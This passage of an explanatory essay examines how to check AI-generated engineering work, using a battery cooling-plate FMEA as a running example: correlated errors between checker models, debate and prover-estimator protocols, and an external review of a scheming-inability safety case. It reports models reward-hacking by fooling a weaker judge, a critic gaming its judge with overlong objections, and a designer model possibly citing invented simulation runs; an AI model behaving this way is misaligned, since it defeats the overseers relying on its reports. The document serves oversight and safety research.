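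Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the model's review only after the person has submitted one, but reviewers may not like this. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two versions of a review tool. One gave them a model's review at the start, and the other let them ask the model questions when they wanted to. They generally preferred to have the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. People who know a design well may need the model's review less, but nobody knows the cooling plate's channels well.

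Labelling a document as AI-written may not make reviewers check it more carefully. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eye movements as they reviewed four short files with planted faults. People had written all the code, but some developers saw a passage labelled as the work of an invented AI tool. The label led reviewers to spend more time, but not to look more closely. A carmaker that wants reviewers to search differently probably has to give them a different task, such as making their own independent list of hazards.

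### Outsiders review a Google DeepMind safety case

Reviewers sometimes have to assess a developer's document without having seen the work behind it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes such a review. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm even if it pursued goals its developers did not intend. Siddique was one of the reviewers, so the review is not independent support for his ideas about how people should work.

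Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which is roughly four months of work for one person. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. Together, these lists contained many of the problems that the team later analysed in detail, and reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work noticed more. The team then examined the document's scope and logic, worked out for itself how the model could cause harm, and checked whether the cited evidence supported the claims. Finally, it wrote three arguments against the safety case. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural tendency to look for supporting evidence.

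Most of the gaps they found were omissions:

- **Purpose.** They could not tell whether the document had supported a real decision to deploy the model or was only research.
- **Definitions.** It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident.
- **System boundary.** It did not specify whether the claim covered the model alone or also its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
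- **Hazards.** It described three threats informally but had no structured hazard log and no argument that the list was complete.
- **Expiry.** It was meant to remain valid for models released within four months, but included no measurable condition for when it would stop applying.

The reviewers also challenged the safety case's assumption that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm, and that a model under similar supervision would therefore need exceptional abilities to do so. They pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and to a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody had to evade supervision in either case. This kind of finding is the most useful because a reader could check every test result in the document and still miss the doubtful premise.

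Some of the criticism may be harsher than the document deserved, because the reviewers applied the standards for a high-risk deployment decision without being sure the document had been used for one. They also praised it as unusually explicit about its reasoning and said that its gaps were typical of the field. Like any hazard analysis, their review is limited because nobody knows which problems all six reviewers missed.

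The team spent much of its time reconstructing information it thought the developer should have supplied. With closer contact, it could have sent the safety case back early and asked for the missing material. At a minimum, the reviewers want descriptions of the system and how people will use it, full details of the tests, sample logs, examples of failures and near-misses, and evidence that the safeguards were in place. They do not insist on direct access to the model. The strongest review would let outsiders rerun the tests and change the conditions. Confidential material could go only to trusted reviewers.

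For the cooling plate, the equivalent would be the load data, the simulation logs, the rejected designs, and permission to rerun the designer model with different inputs. Reviewers would also need to know what the analysis covers. If the carmaker defines the system as the plate alone, the condition of the coolant is somebody else's responsibility, and an FMEA that omits debris can still be complete under that definition. Reviewers who draw their own diagram of the plate, pump, filter and coolant before reading the FMEA are more likely to notice that nobody has analyzed the filter.

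## A second model as checker, and errors that models share

If no engineer has time to write a separate hazard list, the carmaker could ask a second model from another company to write one, or to check the designer model's FMEA. This costs little and seems to follow the old rule that a product's maker should not be its only judge. Safety standards specify how separate a checker must be, but they were written with people and companies in mind, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

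### How separate a checker must be

IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, defines three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that the checkers form their own understanding of the problem and did not develop the system. Managerial independence means that they decide for themselves what to examine and how. Financial independence means that the developer does not control their budget. Boeing's ODA unit lacked financial independence because Boeing paid its members.

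IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires a more independent assessor when the possible harm is greater. If the worst outcome is a minor injury, somebody who did not work on the design may assess it. If an accident could kill a great many people, a separate organisation must assess it. For outcomes between these two, the standard calls for more independence when the design is new or complex, or when the team has little experience with similar designs. By that reasoning, someone from outside the design department should assess a cooling plate whose channels nobody can explain.

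DO-178C, the guidance that regulators accept for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Thirty of them require independence, which means that someone other than the developer, or a tool, verifies the work. For software whose failure would have minor effects, 2 of 26 objectives require it.

A tool can be wrong, so DO-178C and a companion document, DO-330, specify how thoroughly a developer must show that it works. The requirements are stricter for a tool that can insert an error, such as a program that generates code for the aircraft, than for one that can only miss an error. For the most critical software, a code generator must meet level 1, the strictest of five. A checking tool normally needs to meet only level 5, or level 4 if engineers use its results to justify skipping other checks. If somebody verifies the tool's output, the developer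 doesn't have to qualify the tool.

By analogy, the designer model would need the strictest treatment and the second model a milder one. The milder treatment is reasonable only while the plate also gets other checks. If the carmaker cancels its engineers' review because the second model approved the FMEA, a hazard that both models missed will probably reach customers.

### What a different vendor does not change

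These independence rules concern who does the checking, but they do not measure whether the checker tends to miss the errors the designer tends to make. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a theoretical paper on AI in software security, that this gap matters more for models than for people. Two companies can be technically, managerially and financially independent and still license the same model.

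Even models with different names may have a lot in common. Their developers train them on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same base model, and test them on the same benchmarks. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same mistakes.

The carmaker can also create shared errors itself, for example by giving both models the same simulation results, all based on clean coolant. Buying the second model from another company does not prevent these errors.

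### How many errors escape

A coincident failure occurs when the designer model makes an error and the checker misses it. Suppose the designer makes many decisions, such as the width of a channel or the position of a seal, and each could lead it to leave a hazard out of the FMEA. For a given kind of decision, let *b* be the probability that the designer omits a hazard and *t* the probability that the checker would miss the omission. If the two models err independently within that kind of decision, the probability of a coincident failure is *b* × *t*.

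The overall escape rate is the average of *b* × *t* across all decisions. This is not usually the same as multiplying the two averages. The difference is the covariance, which is positive when *b* and *t* tend to be high for the same decisions:

P(escape) = average(*b*) × average(*t*) + covariance(*b*, *t*)

For a worked example, suppose that 10% of decisions are hard for both models.

| Kind of decision | Share of decisions | Designer errs | Checker misses the error | Error escapes |
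|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Average | | 6.8% | 17% | 4.2% |

An engineer who knew only the averages and assumed independence would expect 6.8% × 17%, or about 1.2%, of decisions to produce an error that escapes. The true figure is 4.2%, about 3.6 times as high. The covariance accounts for the difference of 3 percentage points. About 96% of the escaped errors come from the hard decisions.

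An ordinary test of the checker could hide this problem. If an engineer planted errors evenly across all kinds of decision, the checker would miss 17% of them. But it would miss 61% of the designer's errors, because most of those are in the kinds of decision where the checker is weak. Ghanem proposes dividing the second rate by the first to get a coincident-failure ratio, which is 3.6 here. A ratio of 1 would mean the two models fail independently.

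Adding another checker with the same weak spots would reduce the escape rate only to 3.2%, whereas the rate would fall to 0.2% if the checkers' errors were independent. Errors that every checker misses will remain however many checkers the developer adds. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, a 2026 paper on chains of checkers, calls this limit a blind-spot ceiling.

A checker with different weak spots would help much more. Suppose it still missed 17% on average, but only 10% on the hard decisions and about 18% on the easy ones. Then 0.8% of decisions would produce an escaped error, which is lower than if the two models erred independently.

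These numbers are invented, and the carmaker would have to measure its own. It would need designs with known errors, including some that the designer model made, and it would have to repeat the measurement whenever either model changed.

### Forty-eight programs and a million inputs

Software engineers discovered the problem of shared errors long before language models existed. In the 1970s some proposed having several teams write the same program independently, running all the versions together and using the answer most of them gave. If the teams made different mistakes, the majority would nearly always be right.

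In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from a few difficult geometric calculations, where different students had made similar mistakes.

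In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. They used 23 models in five coding tools and had each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 programs never failed on a million new inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. This comparison understates how similar the failures were, because about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences are chance overlaps with one very bad program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Among the 17 Rust programs alone, the researchers counted 419 coincident failures, where about 5 were expected.

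Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

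Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But more than half of the 387 comes from the one very bad program. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so the benefit for a typical program was smaller. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share.

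*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models, several of them small or old. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced. That share was 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

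The overlap was stronger on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Hazard analysis is largely a search for unusual conditions, so a second model may be least independent where the carmaker most needs another opinion.

### How often models share a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement may come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. But it is also tempting to assume that coolant is clean, and two models that both assume this will both miss the clogged channel, even if they assume it for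 separate reasons.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for who developed each model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure adjusts for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right.

They also had nine models judge other models' answers and found that, even after adjusting for accuracy, the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. A carmaker that chooses a different model as judge to avoid self-preference may therefore still get one that is lenient towards mistakes like its own.

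Newer models have not solved this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. They converted each group's average error correlation, *r*, into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*), where *n* is the number of judges in the group. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as about 1.4 independent judges (3 ÷ 2.12).

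| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| Five smaller open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the first row come from different companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The leading models' errors correlated only weakly with those of the smaller models (0.07). Adding the smaller models therefore provided more independent information, but it made the majority vote slightly less accurate than that of the best three alone.

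Other studies have found strong overlap in models' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a 2026 test of nine models from seven families as judges, found that together they provided about as much information as two independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of forecasting, found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research and an unexpected event makes most forecasters wrong at once.

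But the overlap depends on the task. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models checked whether other models' work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming tasks. GPT-5.4 often invented extra requirements in the programming tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview sometimes overlooked missing steps. These overlaps could still be higher than chance, since two independent checkers that were each wrong 10% of the time would share about 5% of their combined errors.

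*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among models from different families to choose the best of several answers. On all seven benchmarks, this worked better than using a single model as the judge. A second model is therefore often useful, but a carmaker shouldn't treat its agreement like an independent engineer's.

### Why a vote would remove real hazards

Voting suits the missile program because every version must answer the same question on every input. A version that outputs "launch" when the other two output "don't launch" is probably wrong. A hazard list is different, because a model that omits the clogged channel has not necessarily assessed it and found it harmless. If one of three models lists the channel and the other two overlook it, a majority vote will delete the hazard.

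The carmaker should instead pool the lists, keeping every hazard that any model found until somebody has checked it. Suppose three models each have a 30% chance of finding a certain hazard, independently of one another. A majority vote would keep that hazard only 22% of the time, which is worse than using one model, while a pooled list would include it 66% of the time. For an obvious hazard that each model finds 80% of the time, voting gives 90% and pooling gives 99%. Pooling would help less if the models tended to miss the same hazards, but a pooled list can never contain fewer real hazards than the best single model's list.

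In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured the benefit of pooling reviews, using the documents and planted errors from *Cross-Context Review*. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the documents. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

Some of this improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from its being a different model from the one that wrote the documents. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, did no better as a reviewer than the model that had written the documents. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved them, and the remaining same-model reviews have no raw output to check. The result is plausible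 but needs to be replicated independently.

Pooling also collects every model's false entries, so engineers have more rows to check. If 24 hazards each appear on only one list and checking each takes an engineer half an hour, the work takes 12 hours, which is reasonable for a battery that could catch fire. Engineers can start with the hazards that several models listed, but they shouldn't approve or delete a hazard based only on whether the models agree.

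Voting may still be useful for narrower questions, such as which part a row refers to. It is riskier for severity scores. If two models rate a hazard 4 and the third rates it 9, the third score may be the only one that reflects the possibility of fire. An engineer should find out why the scores differ before choosing one.

### Checkers that are not language models

A simulation, a physical test or a mathematical proof does not depend on a language model's assessment of plausibility. Ghanem therefore prefers automatic analysis and proof to a second model wherever they can check the relevant property. But each of these methods can find only certain faults.

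| Checker | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of flow and heat | Wrong temperatures and pressures, and overheating when someone tells it to block a channel | Debris, if every run assumes clean coolant, and effects too small for its grid |
| Test of a real plate | Faults in materials or manufacturing that nobody put into the simulation | Rare faults, slow ageing, and a hot cell with no sensor near it |
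| Automatic analysis of the pump controller's code | The types of programming error that its developers built it to detect | Code that correctly carries out the wrong instruction |
| Formal proof about the controller | Any case in which the software breaks a stated rule | A missing or wrong rule, and hardware that behaves differently than the proof assumes |

A formal proof can show that the controller will speed up the pump whenever the coolant leaves the plate at more than 60 °C, for every possible sequence of sensor readings. No test could cover them all. But the clogged channel hardly changes the outlet temperature, so the controller would follow the rule while the cell overheated. The software on the Mars Polar Lander had a similar problem, because its requirements did not mention the false touchdown signal. Ghanem cites seL4, an operating-system core that researchers have proved to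 match its specification. That proof still depends on the specification being right and on assumptions about the hardware and the software that translates the code.

Language models can help choose what these other methods check. A second model might add "debris blocks a narrow channel" to the pooled list, and an engineer could then simulate a blockage in each of the 30 channels. The simulation calculates the temperature, so at that point it does not matter whether two other models consider the hazard unlikely to cause overheating. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar principle to checking facts. When there is a high risk that several models have accepted the same false claim, it has the claim checked against source documents instead of relying on the models' agreement.

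Unlike all the other methods, a physical test can expose a false assumption that nobody knew they had made. If engineers run ordinary production plates for several months, some sealant may flake off and block a channel even though no model or engineer had predicted it. They would notice the blockage only if every cell had a temperature sensor. They would also have to use coolant and plates like those in customers' cars, because freshly filtered coolant and specially cleaned plates would build the original assumption into the test.

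## Cross-examination of one model by another

A second model can check the cooling plate by writing its own hazard list, which an engineer then compares with the FMEA. This requires no answers from the designer model, and the list can include hazards missing from the FMEA. The second model can also question the designer model about the FMEA in front of a judge, who may be an engineer or another model. It usually starts from a claim in the FMEA, asks for the evidence, and has to persuade the judge that the evidence is missing or wrong. The advantage of questioning is that the judge needs to understand only the point in dispute, not the whole plate.

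### How debate works

The best-studied form of this is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A typical debate has four steps:

1. The judge receives a question with two possible answers, such as whether a cell will overheat if debris blocks one channel.
2. One model argues for "yes" and another for "no". They are often two copies of the same model.
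3. For a fixed number of rounds, each model reads the other's earlier arguments and responds to them.
4. The judge, who knows less than the debaters, chooses an answer, and the model that argued for it wins.

Cross-examination is based on the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. A debater with the wrong answer has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the calculation, the opponent disputes a single step, and the first model cites the documentation of a software library. The opponent replies that the company runs a different version of that library. The judge can settle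 the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the program.

An engineer who questions the designer model alone has no opposing model to help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this everyday situation matches consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and a less knowledgeable judge questions it. Researchers mostly use consultancy as the baseline that debate should beat.

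### The experiments of 2024

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the debaters argued for three rounds. They could quote the story, and software showed the judge which quotations matched the text. In consultancy, a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

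| Help the judge received | Model as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model that could read the whole story scored about 93%, so debate closed much but not all of the gap. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser. Letting human judges ask the debaters questions made no difference. When people misjudged a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Those misled by a single adviser had usually failed to get it to reveal the key passage.

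Much of this success came from hiding the story from the judge. A debater with the right answer could quote a decisive sentence that was new to the judge, who could trust it because quotations were verified. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this verification, the other debater could have invented a different story.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, but it did not beat giving the judge the text. On the other tasks, where everyone saw the same material, debate had little or no advantage over having the judge answer alone.

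Consultancy is fairly easy to beat when the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose its answer. The judge then found the adviser equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less likely to accept a right answer but much less likely to accept a wrong one.

The cooling plate case resembles both kinds of task. The designer model's simulation log is like the hidden story, because a questioner who can read it can quote a run in which a cell overheated, and software can confirm the quotation. But if every run assumed clean coolant, the log contains nothing about sealant to quote.

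### Newer models as critics and judges

Reviewing an FMEA is more like criticising one finished piece of work than choosing between two answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this kind of criticism on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic stated whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares the judge's score when it heard both the proposer and the critic with its score when it heard only the proposer. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows, for a sample of correct verdicts, how often the judge had worked through the solution itself.

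| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in judge's score (points out of 100) | Judge did its own check, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

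The last two changes could be due to chance, and the first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what it had read. Five pairs are too few to fully separate the effects of these conditions from those of the models' general ability.

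Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds rarely changed the verdict. A carmaker could therefore ask for one criticism of each important row and spend the remaining time checking those criticisms. It should first test whether the critic finds planted hazards that the judge misses. Programs and puzzles have definite right answers, and Elasky and colleagues do not claim that the result applies to work that is harder to check.

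People may benefit from debate more reliably than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments. The researchers recruited people so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser left it at about 50%. Results varied among model judges without an assigned belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (a drop that could be due to chance), and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

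Even the human result is modest, because guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time. The debaters had no hidden text with verified quotations, which may be one reason these judges did much worse than those in the story experiment. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate as a group added nothing to the gains from reading it. If several engineers judge the same dispute about the plate, they should probably record their verdicts separately before discussing it.

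*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found a significant bias in debates towards whichever model spoke second. It also found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. This helps the judge if the belief is true, but if the model that generated the design wrongly assumes the coolant will always be clean, it may defend that assumption persuasively.

### Training with a critic present

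These experiments used debate to judge finished answers. Debate could also change what a designer model learns, because a model whose answers are criticized during training can't get approval just by sounding reassuring. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve the problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. In a second version, the judge also read a criticism by a copy of the model in training, and the copy received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

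Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its answers got worse. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded truly correct answers. The stability matters more than the small difference in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

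In early runs without a word limit, the critic also learned to win almost every time by writing longer and longer criticisms, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but left less room to explain a complicated objection. A critic of FMEAs with the same incentive might invent hazards or overwhelm the judge with trivial ones. A developer could reduce this risk by rewarding only objections that a simulation confirms.

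### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

Even an honest and capable critic can lose to an obfuscated argument, a long argument that contains a flaw neither side can find. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after it appeared in experiments with human debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. A computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime, but finding its divisors may take impossibly long.

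Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large composite number is prime. It splits all smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. Both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which. If the rules require the honest debater to choose a range and show the error there, it will probably choose a range without a divisor and fail to refute the false argument.

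A safety argument for the plate could have the same form. The designer model might split "no cell will overheat" into one claim for each combination of 30 channels, 50 driving patterns and 10 battery ages, or 15,000 in all. A critic with information about similar plates could assign a high probability to some of these claims being wrong but have no practical way to find them. This can happen without intent, because a thorough analysis can be just as long.

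### Replying with probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The critic, called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and instead estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two models repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. The prover gains if it is right about the direction of an error and loses if it is wrong.

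In the example with ten ranges, suppose exactly one contains a divisor. The estimator can say that each of the ten claims has a 90% chance of being true but that the number is certainly not prime. If a person could check a range directly, the prover might choose one and say that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten, the claim is true and the prover gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. One time in ten, it is false and the prover loses 0.9. On average it gains

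0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover can't profit from a flaw it can't locate, and the estimator doesn't have to locate it either.

The researchers prove two results. For an argument with *d* levels, an honest prover can almost always expect a reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, there is an estimator with somewhat more computing power that limits the prover's average reward to

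(share of questions answered correctly) ÷ *ρ*^(*d*+1) + a small error

A prover that is right 60% of the time can earn at most about 60% of the reward guaranteed to an honest prover. If training finds the best strategies for this game, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly.

The number *ρ* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the smaller claims. If each smaller claim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion should have at most a *ρ*% chance of changing. Suppose a drug's approval depends on whether most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Several studies could be wrong without changing the result, and *ρ* is 4 in this case. But the claim that none of the 30 channels will let a cell overheat is false if any one of 30 smaller claims is false, so *ρ* is 30.

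This is a serious limitation for hazard analysis, which often has to show that every part is safe. The method saves much work only when *ρ* is far smaller than the number of smaller claims. If the developer sets *ρ* too low, the protocol may reject a correct argument. If *ρ* is high, the reward for being right becomes so small that training takes very many debates. The plate's designers could make the argument less sensitive by adding a second line of defence, such as a temperature sensor on every cell that cuts the power. One mistaken claim about a channel would then not be enough to cause a fire.

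The first result also requires the prover to have the answer to every smaller claim. The computation the estimator needs grows very quickly with the number of claims it processes at once, so the prover has to present them a few at a time. The guarantee applies to average rewards rather than to each verdict, and it assumes the person's final judgement is correct.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work is purely theoretical, and they leave experiments with language models to others. Three of the July 2026 version's six authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

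### Looking for reasons to doubt a safety case

Safety engineers have their own version of cross-examination, in which they look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety argument. Defeaters show how the argument itself can fail, unlike the entries in an FMEA, which describe how a part can fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives this defeater for the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind: "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes".

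A record of an overheated cell would be a rebutting defeater, a counter-argument with evidence, for the claim that the plate keeps every cell cool. The use of clean coolant in every simulation would be an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the support for the claim without showing that any cell overheats. A questioner can often find an undercutting defeater without knowing how the plate will fail.

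Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard card for recording defeaters. Each card lists who raised the doubt, what prompted it, which component and conditions it concerns, why it matters, what engineers did about it, and what risk remains. It also keeps the replies, including rejected arguments. A card like this might have kept the 737 MAX engineers' question about a single faulty sensor from getting lost in an email thread. The researchers mention earlier attempts in which language models suggested defeaters and people checked them. Their own two case studies demonstrate the card but do not measure how many real defeaters a model finds or how many it invents.

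Models can also review a safety case against written rules. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed safety cases and similar documents from healthcare, the car industry and computing, and the researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, and most of the models reviewed fairly well. But they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to act on. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews.

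Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but none of the three scores measures how many real flaws a review missed. Written rules are most useful for checking that each claim has evidence and that the parts of the argument connect. These checks would save time on a document like the safety case for an air traffic control system, which can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents.

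### Five questions about the cooling plate

A model from another company can question the designer model about its FMEA, with an engineer acting as judge. The designer model has to support each answer with something the engineer can look up, rerun or measure.

| Question | Evidence the answer must supply | What settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the leak sensor that the inlet-seal row relies on? | Its part number and position | The drawing of the pack tray |
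| Why is the occurrence score for that seal 3? | Failure records for the same seal with the same coolant and temperatures | An ageing test, if the records come from different conditions |
| How do you know that a blocked inlet trips the alarm? | The simulation run and its temperatures over time | A rerun by the engineer, then a test with the real alarm |
| What happens if the cell above the narrowest channel runs hot? | A run with more heat from that cell | The simulation, then a test with real cells |
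| Could anything block that channel? | Its width, the particles the filter lets through, and any source of particles beyond the filter | A simulation with the channel blocked, then tests on real plates |

The designer model's answer to the first question might be that battery packs normally have leak sensors. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that this pack has one. The engineer looks at the tray drawing and finds no sensor. The row's detection score now has to increase, perhaps from 4 to 9, which raises its risk priority number from 108 to 243. This exchange exposes an unsupported claim in a minute or two, and the engineer doesn't need to understand the channels.

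The second and third questions work the same way. If the designer model can't produce the seal records, its score of 3 is a guess. If it names a simulation that does not appear in the log, the row about the alarm has no support, whether the model invented the run or confused two runs.

The fourth question is about a consequence rather than a reason, so the engineer doesn't have to judge whether an explanation is faithful. The engineer can rerun the simulation with the cell producing more heat, and if the cell overheats, the FMEA needs a row about uneven heat.

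Suppose the designer model answers the fifth question by saying that the filter stops every particle larger than 0.5 mm and that the channel is 0.9 mm wide. Both figures are correct, and a judge could easily accept the answer. The questioner replies that the sealant is on the plate's joints, so a flake can come loose after the coolant has passed through the filter. The engineer confirms this on the drawing.

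More argument between the two models about whether the neighbouring channels would carry away enough heat would add little, so the engineer should simulate the blockage instead. Suppose the simulation shows the cell reaching 95 °C while the coolant at the outlet warms by less than one degree. This settles whether a blockage would be dangerous and whether the existing alarm would detect it, provided the simulation is accurate near such a narrow channel. A test with a deliberately blocked plate can confirm its accuracy. Measuring how often sealant comes loose requires separate, long tests of real plates.

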